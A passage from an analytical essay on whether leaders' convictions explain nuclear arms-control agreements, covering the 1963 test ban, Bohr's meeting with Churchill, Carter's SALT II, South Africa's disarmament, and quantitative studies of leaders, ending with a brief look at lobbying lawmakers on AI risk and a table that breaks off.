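The biggest difference was in Moscow. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve nothing more. Soon after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that "evil has brought some good", because people had felt the threat of nuclear war more tangibly. He proposed ending all nuclear tests, signing a non-aggression treaty, and even disbanding both military alliances. The historian Peter Kuznick, in American University's *Norman Cousins*, calls Kennedy's reply lukewarm.

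In November 1962, Kennedy told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States had got its way in the Cuban missile crisis because it had superior forces, and that the West needed to strengthen both its conventional and nuclear forces. This may not have been his whole opinion, since Adenauer was a nervous ally and Kennedy had reason to reassure him. Still, if the crisis changed anyone's policy within weeks, it was more likely Khrushchev's than Kennedy's.

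Kuznick himself dates the change in Kennedy earlier, to the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, which he thinks began to open Kennedy's eyes. He thinks the generals' advice during the missile crisis then deepened Kennedy's contempt for them. Kennedy probably did learn to distrust military advice, which would have made it easier to overrule the Joint Chiefs of Staff on testing. But that distrust does not by itself show that he changed his mind about nuclear weapons.

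### Norman Cousins as go-between

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, had helped found SANE, the best-known American group against nuclear testing. In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked him to visit Khrushchev on Vatican business, including the release of an imprisoned Ukrainian archbishop. Cousins went to see Kennedy first and offered to carry a message. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the president wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way towards them.

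Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December. Khrushchev said they should move "right away" to a treaty, and five days later he sent Kennedy a long letter about one. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already exchanged letters in the weeks after the missile crisis, including the one about evil and good, although Wittner calls the treaty letter their first direct communication since the crisis.

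The talks then stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from a distance, but the Americans doubted that instruments could always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so they wanted to send inspectors. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four visits a year, and persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. The Americans then asked for eight to ten, though Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Early in 1963 Cousins told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, about his trip. Rusk's notes, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, record that Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked". A Soviet contact named Zhukov told Cousins that Kennedy's own science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov also warned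 that Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy", or the Soviet attitude would have to change.

Kennedy sent Cousins to see Khrushchev again in April 1963, this time at Khrushchev's retreat on the Black Sea. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Cousins recalled that he kept repeating that Kennedy was acting in good faith, and Khrushchev told him he sounded like a broken record. Cousins packed his briefcase and said he would have to go home and confess his failure to the president, his wife and his daughters. Khrushchev asked him to sit down and said they would start again. In Wittner's account, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding" but said that the next move was Kennedy's.

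The interview also contains the best evidence against Bidgood's reading of Kennedy. Cousins had talked privately with both leaders within months of the crisis, and he called it a watershed in both men's thinking. He said Khrushchev told him he had nightmares about how close they had come, and that Kennedy was determined never to let anything like it happen again. This account is more direct than anything Kennedy said in public, but Cousins was speaking more than 23 years later, and he got some things wrong. He remembered hearing on a Saturday evening, just before an American deadline, that Khrushchev would remove the missiles, but the news came on Sunday morning. He also said the treaty had "squeaked through" the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19.

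Even if Cousins remembered Kennedy's mood correctly, Kennedy could have been determined to avoid another crisis without having changed his mind about testing. He may only have wanted the same treaty more. Bidgood's account is consistent with that, and the evidence is not enough to tell whether Kennedy's belief became more urgent or he merely got a chance to act on it.

### The speech of 10 June 1963

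When Cousins returned, he urged Kennedy to offer the Russians "a breathtaking new approach". He wrote to Kennedy on 30 April to propose a speech, and submitted a 16-page draft on 1 June. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, used some of it. The State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs had no part in the drafting, and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that the State Department would never have suggested such a speech.

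Speaking at American University in Washington, Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Cold War. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not.

Kennedy's promise not to test in the atmosphere was a smaller concession than it may seem. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, could resume if anyone else did, and remained free to test underground. But the promise went against the Joint Chiefs, who had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" would preserve American superiority. Kennedy made it before he had an agreement, which is reasonable evidence that he wanted one.

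Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet press printed it in full. Wittner says it "proved the catalyst" for the test ban treaty. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the speech itself, so it can't have produced them, although Burr and Montford place the agreement to hold them in the weeks that followed. The speech may have helped with the treaty's terms. Until late that spring Khrushchev had refused to consider a treaty that left out underground tests, and on 2 July he publicly accepted one.

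The Soviet Union's bitter quarrel with China had by then given Khrushchev another reason. Cousins thought Khrushchev had to choose between repairing relations with Beijing and reaching an understanding with Washington, and that the speech helped him decide, or feel that he had decided correctly.

The negotiators reached agreement in only twelve days in July. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The number of inspections, which Cousins had gone to the Black Sea to discuss, therefore no longer mattered. Rusk, his Soviet counterpart Andrei Gromyko and the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

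Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's part important and overlooked but concedes that it was small. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, gave most of the credit for that year's improvement to the three men in the title. He probably contributed most by persuading Khrushchev that Kennedy meant what he said, and then by suggesting the speech. He did not have to convert either leader to a test ban, since Kennedy had given him the message and Khrushchev had been asking for a ban for years. The public campaign also mattered. SANE and similar groups had helped to make radioactive fallout a political problem, and Cousins organised the committee that lobbied for Senate approval.

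### Germany, China and the price of the treaty

Cameron gives a different account of the treaty's purpose. He argues that American leaders used arms control to contain changes in world politics that might have led to war, the most dangerous of which concerned Germany. Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, he argues that Khrushchev put pressure on Berlin largely because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and then try to change its borders. American officials understood this fear, and Rusk thought the Soviet Union might treat a West German bomb as a reason for war.

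By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions, but he was unwilling to force this on Adenauer. The test ban indirectly achieved some of what the trade would have. A country that signed it could not test a first bomb in the air, which would make developing one much harder. In talks around the treaty, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten bargain: West Germany would have less reason to want the bomb if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and Berlin would be safer if West Germany stayed non-nuclear. The United States also agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently. Trachtenberg calls these arrangements a "web of understandings" underlying the treaty.

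China was the other worry. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and he called this the greatest possible danger. His officials hoped that a treaty would press China to stop its nuclear programme, or at least isolate the country if it went ahead. They discussed joining the Soviet Union in military action against Chinese nuclear sites, and Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev. Khrushchev showed no interest. He told Harriman that once the Chinese had nuclear weapons they would be "more restrained".

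The treaty also had to suit people who did not want restraint. The Joint Chiefs accepted it only after the White House agreed to their conditions on further nuclear testing and better monitoring. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer argues that successful agreements usually serve several purposes at once, namely disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. The test ban fits this well, because people who feared fallout, people who feared a German bomb and people who wanted to get ahead of the Russians could all vote for it.

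Prior belief and calculated restraint overlap in Kennedy's case more than the historians' disagreement suggests. He had supported a nuclear test ban since 1956 because he thought it would keep other countries from getting the bomb, and that belief concerned American security as well as the danger of nuclear war. There is little sign that he wanted to restrain the American arsenal for its own sake, and it kept growing.

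Richard Nixon very nearly won the 1960 election, and if he had, he might well have ended up with a similar treaty. He would have faced the same problems in Germany and China, and he was vice president in 1959 when the Eisenhower administration first proposed a limited ban. But he seems less likely to have used the editor of the *Saturday Review* as an envoy, or to have asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Cold War, so the treaty might have come later.

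### Experts with a plan ready

The political scientist Emanuel Adler studied where presidents' ideas about arms control came from. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), he argued that nuclear arms control began with an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a body of knowledge and want governments to act on it. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists, including Schelling and Halperin, developed the theory of arms control at places such as Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation. Several members advised or joined the Kennedy administration and turned the theory into policy. Others explained it to Soviet scientists at private meetings, and over the next decade Soviet leaders came to accept enough of it to sign the ABM Treaty in 1972.

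Adler was mainly explaining the ABM Treaty, but the test ban followed a similar path. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear explosions. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year. In 1959 his administration proposed banning only atmospheric tests, and Kennedy's repeated the idea in 1961 and 1962. The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worked out a version that needed no inspections on Soviet soil. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, the agency's director, William Foster, told a Senate committee that some steps on arms control might soon be negotiable.

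An opportunity may last only months, and a leader who has to start from nothing will probably miss it. Kennedy had a text that officials had been refining for years. Adler's argument therefore explains why the belief produced this particular treaty so quickly, which Bidgood's leaves out.

But the plan had been available since 1959 and made no progress for four years. The experts also disagreed. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, knew as much about nuclear weapons as anyone and campaigned against every version of the ban. Some scientific advice set the talks back. In 1959 the Americans produced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The data caused a long dispute and later proved misleading. If Zhukov was right about Wiesner, a scientist's casual remark also led Khrushchev to expect an offer that Kennedy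 had not made.

### Niels Bohr and Winston Churchill, 1944

Cousins is famous partly because his mission succeeded. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, failed despite having much greater authority and just as good access.

Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the atomic bomb. He became convinced that no country could keep it secret for long. He thought that if the Americans and British used it without warning their Soviet ally, Stalin would distrust them and build his own. He wanted them to tell Stalin that the project existed, without technical details, and to open talks on international control before the bomb was ready. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, agreed with him. When Anderson put a similar idea to Churchill in March 1944, Churchill wrote "on no account" beside it.

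Bohr's supporters nevertheless got him a meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. It lasted about half an hour, much of which Churchill spent arguing with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr, a famously indistinct speaker, never managed to set out his case. As he left, Bohr asked if he might write to Churchill, who answered that he would be honoured to have a letter, but not about politics.

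Franklin Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing in August. The next month, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, to keep the bomb secret from the rest of the world and to have Bohr investigated in case he was leaking information to the Russians. Roosevelt had seemed sympathetic in conversation and then signed the opposite policy, so a go-between can't safely judge success by how well a meeting went.

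Churchill had already rejected Bohr's idea in writing when it came from a minister he trusted, so Bohr's mumbling and Churchill's distractions were probably not the main reasons Bohr failed to persuade him. Churchill saw the bomb as a British and American advantage in the coming rivalry with Moscow. Bohr was asking him to give up that advantage, and his argument did not address Churchill's interest in keeping it. Cousins, by contrast, brought Khrushchev a message that Kennedy had chosen and that Khrushchev wanted to hear.

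Telling Stalin about the atomic bomb project in 1944 might not have achieved much. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were already reporting on it, so Stalin would have learned little except that his allies were willing to tell him. We can't know whether this would have made him trust them more, but his record gives little reason to think so.

### Jimmy Carter's deep cuts

Jimmy Carter, president from 1977 to 1981, came to office with the kind of prior belief that Bidgood considers decisive. He had trained as a naval engineer and worked on nuclear submarines. Before his inauguration, he reportedly asked the Joint Chiefs whether 200 submarine missiles would be enough to deter an attack. In his inaugural address, he said the ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

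Carter's first attempt at an arms agreement failed within ten weeks of his taking office. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in outline to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. Brezhnev had defended this figure against his own military and expected Carter to complete the deal. In March 1977 Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with a plan to cut the total to between 1,800 and 2,000. The plan would also have cut the number of the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles from 308 to about 150. In return the United States would mostly give up weapons it had not yet built. Brezhnev rejected the plan at once, along with a more modest alternative.

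Carter's sincerity may even have hurt him. A president who cared less about nuclear weapons would probably have signed the existing outline and taken the credit. Carter thought the outline too timid. He was also publicly criticising Soviet treatment of dissidents, which made Brezhnev suspect his motives. Negotiating the SALT II treaty took two more years, and the two leaders signed it in June 1979 with a limit of 2,250. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never ratified the treaty.

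After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter told an interviewer that his opinion of the Russians had changed more in a week than in all his previous time in office. This was a real change of mind, away from arms control. Afghanistan was not a nuclear crisis, so it falls outside Bidgood's comparison, but it suggests that a leader's belief in arms control does not always survive a shock. Carter had begun to shift before the invasion. He approved a large new missile, the MX, in the same month that he signed SALT II, partly to win over senators who thought the treaty too weak.

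Nixon was less committed to arms control than Carter but achieved more. The SALT agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. Cameron shows that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about them. He had wanted to bargain from strength, but opposition to the Vietnam War had turned Congress against new weapons, and in August 1969 his missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Without an agreement, the Soviet arsenal would have kept growing while the American one did not. He also wanted a success before the 1972 election. Nixon got further than Carter mainly because Moscow wanted the deal on offer and the Senate was willing to approve it.

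### F. W. de Klerk and South Africa's bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. Within months he decided to end the programme. Engineers dismantled the bombs, and in July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised never to build any more. De Klerk told the public about the weapons only in March 1993.

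De Klerk attributed his decision to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons mostly to the change in the country's position. The government had built the bombs when it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and its forces were fighting Cuban troops in Angola. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement on the Cubans' withdrawal and Namibia's independence. The Cold War was ending as well. De Klerk told parliament that the weapons had become "not only superfluous, but in fact an obstacle" to better foreign relations.

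F. W. de Klerk said in later interviews that he had never liked South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. He had learned of it years earlier as the minister responsible for energy, and said he had thought a bomb was useless in a bush war. His account is plausible, and would mean he opposed the bomb before he became president, but he gave it after the world had praised him for disarming. Officials destroyed much of the paperwork before he revealed the programme, so historians have little evidence to check his account against.

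Critics suspect that de Klerk, who was about to release Nelson Mandela and negotiate an end to white rule, did not want a future government led by the African National Congress to inherit nuclear weapons. He denied this. The timing fits their explanation and his equally well.

South Africa's leader and the threat it faced changed within a year of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. De Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, said in 1987, while the fighting in Angola continued, that South Africa was willing to discuss joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He kept the bombs, so he may only have been trying to delay sanctions. If Botha had stayed in office, South Africa might have kept the weapons a few years longer. But de Klerk would have found it much harder to give them up in 1987, with Cuban troops in Angola and his generals still expecting a wider war.

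### The four questions

| | Did the belief change? | Did that change cause the decision? | Did the other side respond? | Did the result last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kennedy, 1963** | Not about a test ban, though Cuba may have made it more urgent | Mostly no. A prior belief and worries about Germany and China explain more | Yes. Khrushchev accepted a limited ban, partly because of China | Yes, with testing moved underground |
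| **Churchill, 1944** | No | No. He kept to his existing policy | Stalin received no offer | No agreement |
| **Carter, 1977–80** | Not at first. He turned against Moscow after Afghanistan | His prior belief led to the 1977 plan, and his later change of mind helped to stop SALT II | Brezhnev refused deep cuts but signed a smaller deal | The Senate never ratified it |
| **De Klerk, 1989–91** | Probably not, by his own later account | No. A new leader took over as the threat faded | He did not need a rival to agree | Yes |

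## Statistical studies and experiments on leaders

A historian comparing Kennedy with Carter, or Cousins with Bohr, has a few cases and dozens of differences that might explain the results. Researchers with larger samples can rule out more of those differences, but they usually study something further from arms control. They have asked whether it matters who leads a country, which kind of leader can get an agreement accepted at home, and whether outsiders can deliberately change officials' minds.

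### Do individual leaders matter?

It is hard to judge leaders by comparing a country's record under each, because that record often affects when a leader leaves office. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer when an economy is growing. Jones and Olken, the economists who studied leaders' deaths in office, avoided this problem by using deaths from illness or accident, whose timing does not depend on the economy. They had enough data to study 57 of the 77 such deaths. They left out 28 assassinations because the turmoil that leads to an assassination may also hurt the economy.

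For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. They did not expect growth to rise or fall overall, since the death of a bad leader should help and the death of a good one should hurt. In fact the average change was almost exactly zero. They wanted to know whether the changes in either direction were larger than that country's usual ups and downs. Their measure, J, is the squared change in growth divided by what ordinary fluctuations would produce, averaged over all the deaths. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. If they do, it should be

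J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

Here T is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the typical size of a country's yearly fluctuations, and ρ measures how closely successive leaders resemble each other. The quantity of interest is θ, the effect on yearly growth of having a leader one standard deviation better than average.

J was 1.31. With T at five years, σ at 6 percentage points and no resemblance between successive leaders, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This is a large effect, since an economy that grows 1.5 points faster is about 16% bigger after ten years. The chance of getting a result this strong if leaders made no difference was between 2% and 6%, depending on the test. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual at those dates.

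The effect came almost entirely from dictatorships. J was 1.62 among 29 autocrats, which implies about 2.1 points of growth a year, and 1.00 among 22 leaders of democracies, which is the value expected by chance. The deaths of the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties were followed by unusually large changes in growth, but the researchers detected no effect among the 15 whose countries had parties.

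The most likely reason is that an unchecked ruler can turn a personal conviction, good or bad, into policy. Samora Machel, president of Mozambique, set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land. Income per person fell by 7.7% a year during his rule. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the country's rebels, and growth averaged 2.4%. An elected parliament might have stopped Machel, but it might equally have stopped Deng Xiaoping, whose reforms made China richer.

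The result in democracies may also be weak because successive leaders are very alike, in which case ρ is close to 1 and J stays near 1 however powerful they are. Parties competing for the same voters may produce similar leaders, and so may a committee choosing among its own members. Three Soviet leaders died in office between 1982 and 1985, and none of them had accepted Reagan's zero option. Someone applying this method to Soviet arms policy in February 1985, the month before Gorbachev took over, would have concluded that the general secretary hardly mattered.

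Economic growth is also very different from a decision about a weapon. It depends on harvests, prices and the choices of millions of people, so a president who has no measurable effect on it may still have a great deal of control over a treaty. Jones and Olken also tested whether wars and civil wars started or stopped unusually often after leaders died, which is closer to a decision about a weapon. They found no sign of this, but such conflicts are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect.

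Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied nuclear weapons directly. They point out that even in democracies, a nuclear weapons programme is among the most secretive and discretionary things a government does, so a leader's own views can matter more. They argue that former rebels care more than others about national independence, trust allies' promises less and are readier to take risks, which should make them keener to acquire nuclear weapons. Mao Zedong, a rebel for two decades, feared that countries without nuclear weapons would become "nuclear slaves".

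Fuhrmann and Horowitz recorded whether each of 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000 was trying to build nuclear weapons in a given year. Only 41 leaders, in 16 countries, ever tried. Of these, 29 were former rebels, although former rebels accounted for only about 36% of all the leaders' years in office. After allowing for civil wars, alliances, the number of neighbouring countries and other influences, they estimated that a former rebel had a nearly 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4% for other leaders.

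Those percentages are high because they apply to the start of a leader's time in office, when a new programme is most likely. In the whole sample, leaders were seeking the bomb in only about 3% of years. The raw figures for the 1980s, 8.4% for former rebels and 2.2% for the rest, give a better idea of the gap.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of rebels makes it look. "Rebel" here means anyone who had tried to overthrow a government, peacefully or not, including people who resisted a foreign occupation. Nearly half of the 29 led France or Yugoslavia, where much of the next generation of politicians came from the wartime resistance. Six of the Yugoslavs held a rotating presidency for about a year each in the 1980s, and they are unlikely to have each made a separate decision about the bomb. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that their result holds when they leave out the French leaders,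 count every leader once, or compare only leaders of the same country. They also caution that rebels don't come to power at random, so whatever brings them to power may also make a country want the bomb.

Their finding fits Bidgood's view that leaders bring their important beliefs with them. A rebellion in a leader's twenties usually comes long before they take office, and leaders became less likely to start a weapons programme the longer they had been in office. But the researchers had to infer beliefs from biographies, which are only a rough guide. For example, Menachem Begin led an armed underground group before Israel existed, but as prime minister he returned all of the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in exchange for peace.

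### Who can deliver an agreement?

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that his long record of anti-communism protected him from looking weak when he visited Beijing in 1972. The usual explanation is that voters do not see the intelligence reports a president sees, so they have to guess from the president's behaviour whether a rival can be trusted. Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of being safe. If a dove would propose it either way, voters learn nothing from the proposal and should still put the chance at 50%. If a hawk would propose it only when it was safe, voters can be certain that it is. Real politicians are less predictable than this, but voters should still find a hawk's proposal more reassuring.

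*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this with a series of survey experiments. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same peaceful gesture to everyone and vary only the president's reputation. In one experiment about China, whose results were published by Good Authority, making a peaceful gesture instead of leaving relations as they were raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by only 12.

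The 23-point gap is large, but the hawk lost support too. The experiment suggests that making peace is less politically risky for hawks than for doves, not that voters reward hawks for it. Respondents were also judging a fictional president, without guidance from party leaders or months of news coverage, and they would never vote on a treaty.

Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that hawks who make peaceful gestures face a disadvantage in the rival country that could offset their advantage at home. The reputation that reassures a hawk's own voters also gives the other side good reason to suspect a trick. Moscow reacted to Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984 with roughly this suspicion.

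Doves do sometimes get treaties through the US Senate, where approval takes two-thirds of the votes. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), therefore asked what a dove has to pay. They began with a formula for what a politician wants. In slightly simpler notation, it is

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and r is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the fraction is the country's share of influence abroad. Hawks value that influence more, so they have a higher g.

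A politician's ideal level of military spending is therefore √(gr) − r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival spends 0.25 and the country now spends 0.5. A hawk with a g of 2.25 is content with 0.5. If the rival cut its share to 0.16, the hawk would be willing to cut to 0.44. A dove with a g of 1 would like to cut to 0.25 even if the rival did nothing. Senators know this about doves, so they can't tell from a dove's signature on a treaty whether the rival will comply.

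A dovish president can get around this problem by winning over a senator who is both expert and hawkish, because other senators will follow that senator's lead. The expert will want something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. In the model, other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know the president made concessions to get it. The expert knows whether the treaty is safe and would demand more to support a dangerous one, so a small demand means the treaty is probably safe.

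Kreps and colleagues call this price the ratification premium, and compared it in two pairs of agreements.

| Agreement | President | Senate vote | What the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | A new submarine and bomber, which his administration wanted anyway |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | None | A rise of about 4% in defence spending |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Unanimous | Very little |
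| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | A costly modernisation of the nuclear arsenal |

The last two treaties had fairly similar terms. Obama's was in some ways more modest, but many Republican senators doubted that he had got the best deal available.

Carter's case is the most revealing, because he came closer to winning Senate approval for the SALT II treaty than his reputation suggests. His best hope was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose opinion on defence other senators trusted. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked Carter to raise defence spending by at least 4 to 5% after inflation, rather than the 3% he had requested. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4% on 12 December. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the treaty, believes the Senate would have approved it if the vote had been held in mid or late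 August.

That makes Carter's failure weaker evidence that conviction matters little. A president with the same beliefs who had met Nunn's demands in the summer might have got his treaty ratified. But Caldwell may be too optimistic, because Nunn was not fully satisfied even in December, when he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's military decline.

Worse relations with Moscow, and not only hawkishness, could explain the difference in what the presidents had to concede to win votes. In both pairs the Democrat came second, after relations had worsened. Carter sought votes after several Soviet interventions abroad, and Obama after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008.

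Another difficulty is that Democrats voted for arms control whoever was president. In 1988, 98% of Democratic senators who voted supported Reagan's INF Treaty. Only 32% of Republicans supported Obama's New START, and 7% supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton had signed and the Senate rejected in 1999. Nixon and Bush may have won approval for their treaties easily mainly because Democrats favored arms control. Kreps and colleagues admit that they cannot easily separate hawkishness from party loyalty, since the two have the same effects in their model.

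A dove who wins support for a treaty by agreeing to new weapons achieves less restraint overall than you would expect from the treaty's headline numbers.

A hawk who turns against a weapon may be most useful to arms control if he never says so. His signature on an agreement reassures people only as long as they believe he would have refused a bad deal. Once they hear that he has come to hate the weapon itself, they will probably be as suspicious of him as they would be of a dove. If Craig is right that Reagan's staff hid his wish to abolish nuclear weapons, they may have been protecting the reputation that later helped the INF Treaty pass by 93 votes to 5.

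All this research is about leaders who face elections. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) points out that most serious international rivalries include at least one leader who does not. He argues that a leader has to be willing to make peace, which favors doves, and able to get it accepted at home, which favors hawks because they are more believable. Being believable matters more where voters can remove a leader, and willingness matters more where they can't. Peace should therefore be most likely when an elected hawk faces an unelected dove.

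Reagan and Gorbachev were such a pair. In July 1986 Nixon visited Gorbachev and encouraged him to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

Goldfien's other pair is Begin and Anwar Sadat, who ended the rivalry between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. *Time* had called Begin a "superhawk" when he was elected. Israelis reasoned that if even he was prepared to leave Sinai, there must be no alternative, and 75% of them supported the Camp David accords just before parliament voted. Sadat continued with his policy after several of his foreign ministers and senior aides resigned over it.

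Dictators often answer to others, usually generals or party leaders. Goldfien replies that such people know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so a hawk's reputation would not help to persuade them. This is his least convincing step, because the Soviet generals who were furious about the Oka missile understood the treaty well and objected to what it gave away. Gorbachev needed an excuse to replace his defence minister, and got one when a young German landed a plane beside Red Square. A general secretary whom the army trusted might have had less trouble. Sadat had no voters to fear either, but Islamist soldiers assassinated him in 1981, partly because of the peace with Israel.

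Goldfien also selected on success: he chose two cases that succeeded, and both paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove, the combination he favours. He classified each leader from evidence that predated the negotiations, so he did not label people doves because they made peace. But two successes cannot show how often such pairs meet and achieve nothing, and he recommends that researchers next examine every rivalry. Nixon's visit to China, which gave the theory its name, is an awkward case because Mao was not a dove, although he did tell Nixon that he preferred dealing with rightists, as Goldfien would expect.

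Goldfien concludes that a dovish leader in Moscow or Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West. If he is right, people who want restraint between rival powers have focused too much on leaders in Washington.

### Can officials' minds be changed deliberately?

The best evidence that outsiders can change what officials do comes from two experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021). One offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to pay for the results, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs after learning them.

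In the other experiment, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters gets more of them to pay. They later checked which municipalities were sending such letters, and found that telling a mayor about the evidence had made the municipality 10 percentage points more likely to do so. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the difference cannot be due to keener mayors seeking out the information.

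Here politicians changed an actual policy, which a survey cannot show. It was also about as easy a case as one could find. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, hardly anyone opposes them, and a mayor who regrets them can stop. Neighbouring towns gain no advantage by refusing to send their own. Even so, the information changed the outcome in only about one municipality in ten. A president thinking about slowing down a strategic technology faces the opposite conditions. Slowing down is expensive, powerful people object, and a rival may use the delay to get ahead.

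In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to ask policymakers and others in development what effect they expected a programme to have. They then showed the participants the results of studies and asked again. They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence according to how certain each is.

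The officials departed from the rule in two ways. They changed their views more when a programme turned out better than they had expected than when it turned out worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat other subjects the same way, someone promising benefits from a new technology will persuade them more easily than someone warning about it. It is far from certain that they do, since people who work on national security are trained to look for threats and might well lean the other way.

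Nobody has run a comparable trial on AI risk. The closest evidence is the record of campaign groups such as the London-based ControlAI. Its staff meet British lawmakers, explain why some scientists fear that AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had met more than 70 members of the UK parliament and the devolved legislatures in about half a year. Few of them knew much about the subject. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the campaign.

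Those numbers show that a small organisation can meet lawmakers and win their public support, which took Meselson years on biological weapons. They don't show how many lawmakers changed their minds. A politician who agrees to a meeting about AI risk is probably more worried than one who doesn't, and some of the supporters may have held the same view for years. AI was also constantly in the news, so others might have changed their minds without a briefing. ControlAI has no comparison group to distinguish these possibilities.

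The group could easily create one. It could list the lawmakers it hopes to meet, invite a random half first, and compare the two halves' statements, parliamentary questions and votes before inviting the rest. It would need to count everyone it invited, including those who refused, because counting only those who accepted would again bias the result towards lawmakers who were already keen. Votes would be the most informative measure, because a politician risks very little by supporting a statement.

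Even a clear success in such a trial would be evidence only about legislators, most of whom have no immediate say over what a frontier lab builds. They can ask their government to act and leave a prime minister or president to decide what to do if China does not act.

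## How long the agreements lasted

The last of the four questions is whether the result lasted. For each agreement, this means asking both whether it is still in force and whether governments did what they had promised. A treaty can stay in force for decades while one of its members breaks it, and one that has lapsed may already have done most of what it was meant to do.

| Agreement | Start | Status in December 2026 | Cause of any ending | Did governments keep to it? |
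|---|---|---|---|---|
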